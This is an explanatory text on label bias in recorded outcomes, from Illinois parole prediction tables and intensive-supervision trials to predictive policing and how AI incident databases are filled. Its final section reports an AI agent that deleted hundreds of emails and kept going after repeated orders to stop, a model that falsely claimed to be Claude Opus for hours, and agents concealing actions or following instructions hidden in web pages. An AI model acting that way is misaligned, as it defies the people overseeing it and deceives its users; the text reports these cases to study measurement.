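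Guerdan and colleagues use a version of the formula that changes only how much each record counts in training, so it works with many other kinds of model. With *d* at 0.60 and *f* at 0.05, a recorded failure counts as 1.73 failures minus 0.73 of a success, and a recorded success counts as 1.09 successes minus 0.09 of a failure. With these weights, Ohlin's 1,392 recorded violators and 3,549 recorded successes give about 2,080 failures, or 42% of the men, as before.

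### Reweighting towards equal rates

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, correct for bias without using error rates. They assume that the true outcomes would satisfy some standard of fairness, for example that two groups would fail equally often. They also assume that the people who made the records were trying to be accurate, so the records differ from the truth only as much as is needed to produce the gap between the groups. Under these assumptions, the bias multiplies the odds of a recorded failure (failures divided by successes) by a constant within each group, and weighting the records can cancel that constant.

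The statistician first trains a model on the unaltered records, then compares each group's average predicted risk of failure with the overall average. If a group's average is too low, the statistician gives more weight to recorded failures in that group and less to recorded successes. If it is too high, the weights change in the opposite direction. The statistician then retrains the model and repeats the comparison until the averages match. The labels stay the same, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage, since a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

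The two groups of 1,000 parolees have recorded failure rates of 6% and 12%, but a true rate of 20% in both. The gap closes when a recorded failure counts 1.46 times as much as a recorded success in the first group and 0.68 times as much in the second. Both groups then have a predicted rate of 8.5%, which removes the false difference but is still less than half the true rate, because the weights only move risk from one group to the other. The same records would also fit true rates of 12% and 24%, in which case the procedure would have erased a real difference.

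Jiang and Nachum tried the method on the COMPAS data, requiring equal rates of predicted reoffending across groups. Their measure of the gap between groups fell from 0.20 to 0.02, while the share of wrong predictions rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. They measured errors against rearrest, the only outcome in the data, so the test can't show whether the model became better or worse at predicting crime.

In another experiment, using images of handwritten digits, the researchers could check the results against the true labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2, whatever they showed. A model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of new images correctly, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. Reweighting raised the first figure to 96.2%. This is impressive, but the researchers had set the method to make 2s 10% of its predictions, which was their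 true share, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for crime.

Whether a fairness requirement corrects the bias depends on which one is chosen. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses records in which officials miss some of the positive cases (here, failures) in one group only. Under certain conditions, the best model can be recovered either by giving that group's recorded failures more weight, until failures make up the same share of both groups' records, or by requiring the model to flag the same share of recorded failures in both groups. Adding a requirement of equal false positive rates prevents this recovery, because the records list the missed failures as successes, and a model that correctly flags them appears to be raising false alarms.

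### When only some failures are marked

In some datasets, a recorded failure is reliable, but the absence of a record is only weak evidence that no failure occurred. Computer scientists call learning from such data *positive and unlabelled learning*, because some failures are labelled and every other case is unknown. The COMPAS analysis by Fogliato and colleagues is an example, since it considers people who reoffended but were not recorded as having done so.

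If officials make no false records and detect the same share, *d*, of failures in every kind of case, the statistician can recover the true risks by dividing the recorded risks by *d*.

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto suggested in 2008 that *d* could be estimated from the records themselves. The statistician fits a model that predicts which cases get marked, then averages its predictions over the marked cases. This works when the predictors separate failures from successes perfectly, because every marked case then has predictors that guarantee failure, and its predicted chance of a mark is *d*. Parole predictors do not separate them nearly that well. In Ohlin's table, the average recorded risk of the men who violated parole was 34%. Taking 0.34 as *d* and dividing the recorded rates by it would give a true violation rate of 82% overall, and above 100% in every group with a score below zero.

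An analyst who gets an impossible answer can at least tell that the assumption is wrong. A detection rate that varies with the predictors is more dangerous, because the results can then look reasonable. Fogliato and colleagues mention newer methods that allow for this, if the analyst can say which predictors affect detection or can assume that the errors rise or fall steadily with risk. When a predictor such as a man's neighbourhood affects both his behaviour and his chance of being caught, the records don't show how much of the pattern is due to each.

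### Modelling how the record came about

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models how outcomes are recorded, treating each person's true outcome as unknown. In a Bayesian model, the statistician gives a range of plausible values, called a prior, for every unknown number, including those that describe how true outcomes lead to records. The computer then narrows these ranges as far as the data allow.

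Their main example is diabetes. An American health survey asked people whether they had ever received a diagnosis, and also measured their blood sugar. The researchers could therefore fit their model to the diagnoses alone and check its predictions against the blood tests.

The model gives each person a hidden severity, which depends on the usual predictors. Anyone above zero has diabetes, but doctors diagnose it only above a higher threshold, and uninsured people have to be more severely ill before they get a diagnosis. Diagnoses alone can't show where the thresholds lie, so the researchers took them from earlier research. About 14% of adults had diabetes, and 16% of insured and 29% of uninsured diabetics did not know it. Thresholds of 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people roughly reproduce those figures. (On the model's scale, a shift of 0.38 lowers a rate of 14% to about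 10%.)

Ordinary regressions on the diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. Adding insurance as a predictor made the underestimate worse for uninsured people, because they had fewer diagnoses. The new model's predicted risks were close to the true ones, with a mean squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.014 for the regressions and 0.011 for a model trained on the blood tests. The share of people it classified correctly rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%. The test also favoured the new model, because the earlier research had used the same series of health surveys.

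Mikhaeil and colleagues also tested their model on the invented population in which police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. An ordinary forecast of behaviour in this population got worse when it included the neighbourhood. Their model included the neighbourhood and predicted behaviour almost as well as a regression trained on behaviour itself, with errors unrelated to the level of policing. But they had centred the priors on the true values for two crucial numbers, the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour and behaviour's effect on arrests.

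The researchers could not have estimated those numbers from the arrest data, which show only the neighbourhood's total effect on arrests. That total is its direct effect through policing plus its effect on behaviour multiplied by the effect of behaviour on arrests. A total of 0.40 could come entirely from policing, or it could equally be 0.32 from policing and 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4) from behaviour. More arrest data would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not help to divide it. When the researchers put in wrong values for the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour, the predictions became less accurate, and the errors again depended on where people lived.

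In that situation, the model lets an analyst see how much the predictions depend on the guess. The analyst can enter a wide range of values and get correspondingly uncertain predictions, or change one value at a time and see how the predictions change. An ordinary regression on arrests also relies on a guess, but its output doesn't show this.

### Outcomes that exist only for people released

None of these corrections deals with selective labels, because a man whom the parole board kept in prison has no recorded outcome to correct.

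One remedy is to give more weight to released people who resemble those in prison. If the board released one in five men with a certain history, each released man counts as five. Guerdan and colleagues combine such weights with their correction for recording errors. Weighting requires the board to have released at least a few men of every kind, and the files to contain everything that influenced both the board's decision and the outcome. It would fail for the heavy drinkers whom the board paroled only if a sober relative would take them in, since nobody recorded the relative.

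Guerdan and colleagues tested the corrections in a simulation with 60,000 cases. When they supplied the true error rates, using both corrections gave 73% to 75% correct predictions. Correcting only for recording errors gave 67% to 69%, and a model trained on the true outcomes got 77%. When they had to estimate the error rates and the weights, using both corrections gave 65% to 69%, which was no better than correcting only for recording errors.

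They also found that a decision can change the error rates. They re-examined the hospital programme that had used costs as a stand-in for illness. Among patients in general, 37% of those without high medical need had costs that wrongly indicated it. Among patients enrolled in the programme, the figure was 64%, probably because closer supervision led to more spending. An error rate measured in one group would therefore have been badly wrong for the other.

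Another approach uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described it in 2017, calling it *contraction*, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same idea in 2018 to study bail decisions in New York City. Suppose two parole board members each decide 1,000 cases, assigned to them at random. The lenient member releases 800 men and the strict member releases 600.

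To test a score, the analyst takes the 800 men the lenient member released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 with the worst scores. That leaves 600, the same number the strict member released. In this example, 90 of the 200 men removed had failed.

| | Lenient member | Strict member | Lenient member's releases after removing the 200 worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
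| Released | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Recorded failures | 200 | 130 | 110 |
| Failure rate among those released | 25.0% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

Selection by the score was better than the strict member's, and the analyst did not have to guess any missing outcomes. The cases were assigned at random, so the two members faced similar men and the difference can't be due to an easier caseload. The comparison also requires that officers supervise and record both members' men in the same way, and that the score was fitted to other cases.

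If the lenient member would also have released everyone the strict member did, the men whom only the lenient member would release had a failure rate of 35%, because releasing 200 more men led to 70 more failures. There is no outcome data for the 200 men whom even the lenient member kept in prison, so if all 1,000 had gone free, the failure rate could have been anything from 20% to 40%.

None of this removes label bias. If officers watch some men more closely and the score therefore rates those men as risky, removing them will lower the number of recorded failures whether or not it prevents any crime. New York was a favourable case in this respect because the main outcome was whether a defendant missed a court date, which the court itself can observe.

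### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When nobody knows the error rates, an analyst may still be able to set limits on them and calculate the range of true rates those limits allow. The formula gives the highest true rate when *d* and *f* are both at their lowest, and the lowest true rate when both are at their highest.

Suppose experts agree that Illinois agents caught 60% to 90% of the men who broke parole and wrongly sent back at most 5% of the others. The overall violation rate must then have been between 27% and 47%. The error rates might have differed between men with good and bad scores, so the next step is to allow each group its own error rates.

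| Score | Recorded rate (%) | Lowest true rate (%) | Highest true rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 15.6 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| Below zero | 43.9 | 45.7 | 73.1 |

The ranges do not overlap, so the men with scores below zero broke parole more often under any combination of errors within the limits. The size of the difference is far less certain, since the ratio could be anything from 1.8 to 5.9. An analyst can also calculate how bad the records would have to be to cast doubt on the conclusion. Here, the ranges begin to overlap only if agents might have caught as few as 34% of the violators in the better-scoring group.

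These bounds apply to breaking parole in any way. For new crimes alone, the recorded rates were much closer together in absolute terms and the agents' detection rate is harder to guess, so the conclusion would be weaker.

*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) uses instruments to extend bounds to regression models. An instrument is a fact that affects one part of a process but not another. For example, a factory closure might drive some men back to crime without changing how closely agents watch them. Any change in recorded failures after the closure must then come from behaviour. The paper also reviews work by Arthur Lewbel, who showed in 2000 that a suitable instrument of this kind can yield exact estimates. Such instruments are hard to find, because agents may well visit more often when they hear that a factory has closed.

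### Auditing a random sample

The most dependable remedy is to find out what happened in a small random sample of cases. The analyst pays for careful interviews, or whatever else will establish the true outcome, and uses the results to correct the rest of the records.

The two groups of 1,000 parolees had 60 and 120 recorded failures. A small audit can settle whether both had a true failure rate of 20% or had true rates of 12% and 24%. Both explanations fit the records, but they imply different numbers of unrecorded failures in each group. The example still assumes that every recorded failure is genuine. The auditors investigate 100 randomly chosen men from the recorded successes in each group.

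| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes | 940 | 880 |
| Hidden failures expected in 100 audits if both true rates are 20% | 15 | 9 |
| Hidden failures expected in 100 audits if the true rates are 12% and 24% | 6 | 14 |

If the auditors find 15 and 9 failures, the estimated totals are 60 + 0.15 × 940, or 201, for the first group and 120 + 0.09 × 880, or 199, for the second. Chance could still produce a difference of about 8 percentage points between the two estimated rates. That margin is wide, but it still makes the 12-point difference in the other explanation unlikely. An audit of 20 men in each group would have been too small to show this.

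The auditors have to choose the men at random. If they investigate only cases that somebody found suspicious, they will overestimate the rate of hidden failures, and may do so mainly for the group that officers already distrusted. The auditors also have to determine what the men did much more accurately than the officers did. If the men in one group are less willing to talk to an interviewer, the audit will have its own label bias.

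If records of failure can also be false, the audit has to include men recorded as failures. For example, auditors could investigate 200 men chosen at random from all 4,941 in Ohlin's file.

| | Really broke parole | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failure | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Recorded success | 36 | 104 | 140 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

The audit alone gives a true violation rate of 44%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. But 30% of the audited men had a recorded failure, compared with 28.2% of all the men, so the sample contains slightly too many violators. The analyst can correct for this by adding the average error found in the audit to the rate in the full record. Among the 200 audited men, the auditors found 36 missed failures and 8 false ones, a net undercount of 28, or 14 percentage points. Adding 14 to 28.2 gives a corrected rate of 42.2%.

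Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this approach *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. They had in mind labels produced by a machine-learning model, but the same arithmetic applies to labels produced by a parole agent. Errors in these labels make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

In this example, 44 of the 200 labels are wrong, so the margin of error shrinks only from 6.9 points to 6.3. A refinement that relies less on the recorded labels when they are poor gives an estimate of 42.9% with a margin of 5.8 points, about the same margin as an audit of 280 men alone. If only 5% of the records had been wrong, the basic method would have reduced the margin to about 3.3 points, which an audit alone would have needed more than 800 men to match.

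An audit of 200 men is enough to estimate an overall rate, but too small to correct a table with ten score groups. The two lowest groups in Ohlin's table contain about 4% of the men, so a random sample of 200 would include about eight of them. An analyst who cares most about those men can audit a larger share of them, as long as the analyst chooses men at random within each group and accounts for the different shares in the calculation.

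### What has to come from outside the record

Each of these methods requires at least one fact that the recorded outcomes don't contain. With most of them, the analyst assumes this fact, but in an audit they have to collect it.

| Method | What has to come from outside the record |
|---|---|
| Correcting a single rate | Both error rates, or two facts from which to calculate them |
| Regression with misrecorded outcomes | The right curve, and assurance that errors are equally common for everyone |
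| Reweighting | How the groups' true outcomes compare |
| Learning from partly marked failures | The detection rate, or what it depends on |
| Bayesian model of the recording process | How recording differs between kinds of people |
| Weighting released people | Assurance that the files contain everything that influenced both release and outcome |
| Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers | Assurance that cases were assigned at random and recorded alike |
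| Bounds | Limits on the error rates |
| Audit | The true outcomes for a random sample |

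## How recording practice and the forecast itself change later records

An audit shows how accurate the records were in the years it covers. If officials later change what they look for or write down, the audit's error rates go out of date, and so does any score that relies on them. Officials can also change the records by using the score to decide whom to watch.

### The fall in Illinois violation rates

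Ohlin had data on 17,097 paroles from two Illinois prisons between 1925 and 1945. The violation rate fell from 57% in 1926 to 26% in 1943, a decline he described as steady.

Illinois's experience table, built on men paroled between 1925 and 1935, forecast too many violations for men paroled later. Schuessler describes two checks. Hakeem compared the forecasts with the records of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that violation rates were consistently lower than forecast, with an average difference of about 13%. Ohlin then checked 8,013 men paroled from 1936 to 1944 and also found significantly fewer violations than forecast. The average violation rate had dropped from 44% in 1925–35 to 29% in 1936–44.

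The table still ranked the men well, because the rates fell by a similar proportion in nearly every score group. A table by Barkev Sanders held up less well. He built it from data on 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 released in the following six months. The violation rate rose regularly from the best scores to the worst in the first sample, but the pattern was erratic in the second.

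### Why the rate may have fallen

Too much changed in Illinois at once for anyone to identify the cause from the rates. Burgess (1936) listed some of these changes in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, a speech to the American Prison Association. The governor had chosen a parole board with less regard to politics, specialists now examined every new prisoner, and the prisons ran classes to prepare men for release. The board had received prediction reports since 1933. In Chicago, the police knew of fewer major crimes in 1935 than in any year for some time.

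Wartime jobs are an obvious explanation for the decline in the later years. But if the decline was as steady as Ohlin said, it also continued through the early 1930s, when work was hardest to find.

Burgess concluded in 1937 that the prediction reports had helped the board choose better risks, and that this was a major reason for the decline in the failure rate. The rate also fell within each score group, which limits how much the reports can explain, because paroling more men with good scores would have lowered only the overall rate. The board may still have chosen better men within each group by considering things the score left out, such as a man's attitude at his hearing.

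Changes in supervision could have raised or lowered the rate. An agent may keep a man out of trouble by finding him a job, but will catch more violations by visiting him more often.

A change in recording could have produced the same figures without any change in behaviour. The fall from 44% to 29% is about a third, and every group's recorded rate would have fallen by that proportion if agents had become a third less likely to record a failure, whatever the man's score.

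The little evidence about recording points the other way, at least for broken rules. Minor violators rose from about 11% of the men in Burgess's Joliet table to 16.5% in Ohlin's, while major violators fell from 17% to 11.7%. If the authorities had become stricter about the rules, as Ohlin thought, they were probably recording more rule-breaking while the overall rate fell. Some of the fall in major violations may also have happened because they returned men early for broken rules. The comparison is rough, however. Both tables total about 28%, although Ohlin found much higher rates in the late 1920s, so he and Burgess probably selected their cases or followed them up differently.

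Other records could help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Jobs and war | Parolees' employment, by month and county |
| Selection | The share of applicants paroled each year, and the board's reasons |
| Supervision | Each agent's caseload, visits and efforts to find men work |
| Recording | Violations that agents knew about but didn't act on |

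The most useful addition would be an outcome that parole agents didn't control, such as arrests by the police. If warrants had fallen by a third while arrests of parolees stayed level, a change in recording would be the likelier explanation. The FBI was already collecting fingerprint reports, but local police didn't send in all of them. Another test would be to give current agents a sample of old files with the outcomes removed and ask when they would have requested a warrant. This would show whether their standards had changed, though not whether they were noticing more.

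### Ohlin's yearly adjustment

Paroles in Illinois could last five years, so a table built only on completed paroles was always several years out of date. Ohlin found a way to reduce the delay to one year. He noticed that the ratio of total violations to first-year violations in each score group changed very little over time, so he could count the first-year violations among recent parolees and estimate the total by the end of their paroles.

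For example, 400 men in one score group have all finished parole. Of these, 80 violated it in the first year and 120 violated it at some point, a ratio of 1.5. Among 300 men with the same score who were released more recently, 40 violated parole in the first year. Multiplying 40 by 1.5 gives an estimate of 60 violators over the whole period, or 20%, compared with 30% for the older cases. Each year, the statistician drops the oldest cases and adds the newest. When Ohlin tried this on past data, the average error in the estimated rates was only 2%.

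Adjusting the parole table can correct an outdated rate, but it can't correct bias in the label, because the table's error is measured against warrants. If agents became a third less likely to ask for a warrant, the adjusted table would soon show a third less risk, even if parolees behaved exactly as before. If agents had always been stricter with men from the city, the first-year and final counts would contain the same bias, and the adjustment wouldn't remove it.

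The table's accuracy also depends on the timing of violations staying the same. If the authorities started returning men to prison after eight months instead of fourteen, the first-year count would rise but the final count would not. The table would then overestimate the risk until enough men had finished parole under the new policy. Schuessler adds that even an up-to-date table may predict individual outcomes no better than the overall rate does.

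### When the score decides who is watched

In their 1951 introduction to Ohlin's manual, Burgess and Sellin proposed using experience tables to plan supervision. They argued that a man with one chance in twenty of violating parole needs less supervision than a man with fifteen chances in twenty, so officers should concentrate on the worse risks. This makes sense for preventing crime, but it causes a problem for anyone who later updates the table.

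Suppose a department follows this advice with two groups of 1,000 men who break the rules equally often.

| | Better scores | Worse scores |
|---|---|---|
| Men who break the rules | 400 | 400 |
| Supervision | Ordinary | Strict |
| Share of rule-breakers detected | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded violators | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |

A statistician who refits the table to these records will find that men with worse scores fail twice as often. The records will seem to confirm the score, even if the original difference between the groups was due to chance, and officers will have a new reason to watch the second group closely. The false difference will persist as long as the department supervises the groups this way, and it will grow if the department responds to each new table by shifting more officer time to the second group.

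Ohlin came close to describing this problem. He wrote that when minor violations far outnumber major ones in the worst score groups, it is safe to conclude that the men who most need close supervision are getting it. But he also counted those minor violations in his table as evidence that the men were bad risks.

Strict supervision can also hide a real difference if it works. If it halved the second group's rule-breaking to 20% and still detected half of it, both groups would have a recorded rate of 10%. A statistician might then conclude that the score was useless, and the department might stop the supervision that was keeping the rate down.

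### The trials of intensive supervision

The best evidence on how supervision changes the record comes from an American experiment. Petersilia and Turner's *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (1993) reports on 14 programmes in nine states, which ran between 1986 and 1991. Researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 people on probation or parole to intensive supervision or to a control group, which usually received routine supervision. Officers in the intensive programmes saw people 5.8 times a month on average, against 1.6 under routine supervision. They also carried out more drug tests and enforced the rules more strictly.

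| Recorded within one year (%) | Intensive, all sites | Routine | Intensive, Houston | Routine, Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical violation | 65 | 38 | 81 | 33 |
| Any arrest | 37 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Return to prison | 24 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

The Houston figures give a cleaner comparison than the overall figures, which cover all 14 sites for intensive supervision but only eight for routine supervision. The 14 sites also include Milwaukee, where judges and officers overrode the random assignment.

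In Houston, the two groups should have been about equally likely to break rules before the programme began, because people were assigned to them at random. But a score fitted to technical violations would put the closely supervised group's risk at about two and a half times the other group's, while a score fitted to arrests would show little difference. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, reports no significant difference between the Houston groups in rearrest or reconviction.

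Intensive programmes also impose more rules that people can break, so detection probably doesn't explain the whole gap in technical violations. The number of meetings alone doesn't determine the rate either. In Macon, Georgia, officers saw both groups 16 to 18 times a month, and nearly everyone had a technical violation. In Waycross, also in Georgia, officers saw people even more often, but fewer than 40% of either group had one.

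Intensive supervision could prevent crime even if arrest rates are similar with and without it. If it reduced crime by 20% but made each crime 25% more likely to lead to an arrest, the number of arrests would stay the same. Petersilia and Turner caution that recorded reoffending reflects enforcement as well as behaviour. In Ventura, California, police arrested 32% of the intensive group and 53% of the control group, so close supervision may have prevented some crime there.

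The researchers also tested Ohlin's belief that technical violations are a sign of new crime. In the California and Texas programmes, people with more technical violations generally didn't have more arrests. This counts against his view, but the test may understate the connection because some violators went back to prison and so had less time in which to be arrested.

Applying Houston's ratio to other places would be a mistake. Doleac and LaForest (2022) reviewed studies of probation and parole and found that the evidence on their effects was still "extremely limited".

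### Predictive policing

The same problem can arise when police use past records to decide where to patrol. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug crime records from Oakland, California, through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells forecasts of where crime will happen. They compared the results with estimates of drug use based on public health data.

According to the American Mathematical Society's summary of Lum and Isaac's results, the simulated patrols targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This disparity came from the existing records, before the simulated patrols had added anything to them. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added those arrests to the data, the algorithm increasingly recommended the same places.

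One weakness is that Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime happened from where drug users lived. Their organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the feedback would occur even if those estimates were wrong and the original data were representative. This is true, but only because the simulation assumes that extra patrols find extra crime and doesn't measure how much more they would find in Oakland.

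The strength of the feedback depends on whether the records come from patrols or from the public. In a hypothetical city, the second of two districts has 10% more crime than the first. Police start with equal patrols, record only the crimes those patrols discover, and divide each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's records. In the first year they record 10% more crime in the second district, so the next year they send 10% more patrols there. The extra crime and extra patrols together then produce 21% more recorded crime. After ten years, the second district gets 72% of the patrols, and after 25 years it gets 92%.

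Reports from the public limit this effect because people can report a crime regardless of where the patrols are. If public reports made up about two thirds of the records, and people reported the same share of crimes in both districts, the second district's share of patrols would settle at about 54%, compared with its 52% share of the crime.

PredPol defended itself with a similar argument in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it doesn't forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, and that it prefers more objective data. Police usually learn of car thefts, for example, from the owners' reports. This is a good reason to doubt that PredPol's real forecasts would behave as they did in the simulation. The forecasts could still be biased, though, because victims in some areas may be less willing to call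 the police.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that Lum and Isaac's study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The Markup found few independent studies of predictive policing software, because its makers had not published their raw data.

### Checks to build into the system

The simplest precaution is to record how each person was supervised as well as the outcome. The log should include the dates of visits and drug tests, the rules imposed, any violations the officer let pass, and whether the officer had seen the score. It should also show when the department changed its rules, so a later analyst doesn't mistake a new policy for a change in behaviour.

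In the example of the two groups of 1,000 men, officers might make 4,000 visits to the first group and 8,000 to the second. They would record 100 violators in the first group and 200 in the second, which is 2.5 per 100 visits in both. This would suggest that the second group had more recorded violators because officers visited it more often. It wouldn't prove this, because an officer who visits after a tip-off is more likely to find a violation than one on a routine visit.

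Random checks avoid that problem. Officers could draw names by lottery from every score group, make the same unannounced check on each person, and record the results separately from those of their other visits. If a check catches a rule-breaker half the time, checking 300 men from each group would find about 60 rule-breakers in each. The department could use these results to refit the score while still sending officers wherever they thought the risk was greatest.

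To find out what strict supervision does, the department also has to withhold it from some people whose scores would normally put them under it. It might randomly choose 200 of the 1,000 men with worse scores and give them ordinary supervision. About 20 of them will have a recorded violation if they break the rules as often as the men with better scores, and about 40 if they break them twice as often. Random checks on these 200 men and on the 800 still under strict supervision would show whether strict supervision reduced rule-breaking.

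Deliberately supervising dangerous people less closely is hard to justify, and the trial evidence for lighter supervision is limited to low-risk people. Barnes and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned low-risk people on probation or parole to standard or lighter supervision and found no significant difference in arrests for new crimes over the next year. A department could first try lighter supervision with people who only just qualify for strict supervision, since mistakes with them should do less harm, but the results might not apply to people with the worst scores.

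## How AI incident reports become outcome records

In Illinois, a parole agent and the authorities above him decided whether a parolee's misconduct went on file. An AI incident goes through more steps to reach a public dataset. Someone has to notice it and tell others, and then a database's editors or software have to pick it out of the news. Most of the people involved never deal with one another.

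*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from event to database entry into six filters: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by a database, and fit with the database's scope. An event that fails at any filter leaves no entry. The detection rate *d* is therefore the product of six pass rates, so modest differences at each filter multiply. Suppose that, of the events that reach it, each filter passes 50% of one kind and 80% of another. Out of 1,000 events of each kind, about 16 of the first and 262 of the second will reach the dataset, and the second kind will look about 17 times as common.

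Mengesha and colleagues don't quantify any of the filters, but they expect harm to pass through most easily when it is sudden and dramatic and the person harmed speaks English and complains. If a credit-scoring model slowly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the harm may never be recorded. The same label bias enters here at six points instead of one or two.

### From the event to a public report

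One event that passed all six filters took place in February 2026. It involved an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. The agent ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw and had access to the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails and continued after several orders to stop.

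Detection was easy because Yue saw what was happening. Usually it depends on the user noticing a problem, and many users have no reason to look. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a model that failed to start Claude Opus, a more capable system, and then answered as if it were Claude Opus for seven hours before admitting it. A user who never questioned the answers would have had nothing to report. An agent that conceals its actions well will leave fewer records than one that conceals them badly, which makes concealment harder to forecast from those records.

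The next filter is attribution, which requires someone to recognise that an AI system was responsible. This was obvious in Yue's case. But when a company's website goes down, its engineers may blame a faulty setting, or the colleague who gave the agent too much access. People can also wrongly attribute incidents to AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts alleged harms, and many of its titles describe a video or voice as "purportedly" AI-generated. Some of those will turn out to have been faked without AI.

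Incident records depend largely on what the developer and the company using the agent decide to keep. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public reports usually leave out the agent's written reasoning and browser history, which may be sensitive. Without this material, an investigator may know that an agent sent private data to a stranger but not whether it misunderstood the user or followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

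Most people can choose whether to disclose an incident. An accountant whose agent deletes a client's files will probably restore them from a backup and say nothing, and a professional developer may be bound by confidentiality. Companies can also choose what to disclose. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had published no such figure for Gemini as of May 2026. An analyst who counted only company disclosures would find a problem at OpenAI and none at Google.

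### From a report to a database entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions and found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of them (84%). Most contributors submit articles they come across, and an editor then decides whether each article describes an incident. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people happen to read.

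The editors' own research has the same effect. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. In the previous three months, he ran similar searches of news sources in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe. These searches make the database more complete, but a country's count can rise solely because an editor chose to search there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

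The other large source is automated: the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

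The two databases also have different scopes. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. In December 2026 the OECD monitor's hazards included AI-driven cyberattacks on two Greek ministries, which officials had stopped in time, and interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might wipe out humanity. The attacks were near misses, which a forecaster would want to study, but the interviews were only a warning. Anyone who uses the hazard count has to read the entries to separate the two.

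A single entry can also combine an actual event with a warning. After an AI-assisted attack on the British welfare department disrupted benefit and pension services, a minister advised people to keep two bank accounts. The monitor classified this story as a hazard because, according to its AI-generated explanation, the article was mainly about the advice and described no actual harm to people's accounts.

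### What the sources contain

| Source | How cases get in | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers' submissions and editors' research | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Automatic sorting of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (first half of 2026) |
| *Scheming in the wild* | Posts on X, scored by a language model | 698 incidents (October 2025 to March 2026) |
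| Company disclosures | The company's own decision | No common count |
| Reports required by law | Developers' reports to authorities | No public case list |

The first row comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), which took the figures from a tracker at MIT. The database has since grown, and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July. The OECD's combined total of incidents and hazards had risen from 14,530 to about 19,565 by early December.

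The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. Much of the growth came from older events that the editors had only just found, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI was becoming more dangerous. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, but rightly doesn't treat that share as a measure of how often the harm occurs.

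### One incident, many reports

An incident is an event, and a report is one account of it. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had about four reports for every incident. If an analyst counted reports instead of incidents, an event that 50 newspapers covered would count 50 times as much as one that a single local paper covered. In *Scheming in the wild*, for example, the Yue case accounted for 112 of the 895 posts at the last stage before the researchers merged duplicates.

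Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Using a language model, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the increase from almost tenfold to threefold, and with so few cases even that could easily be chance.

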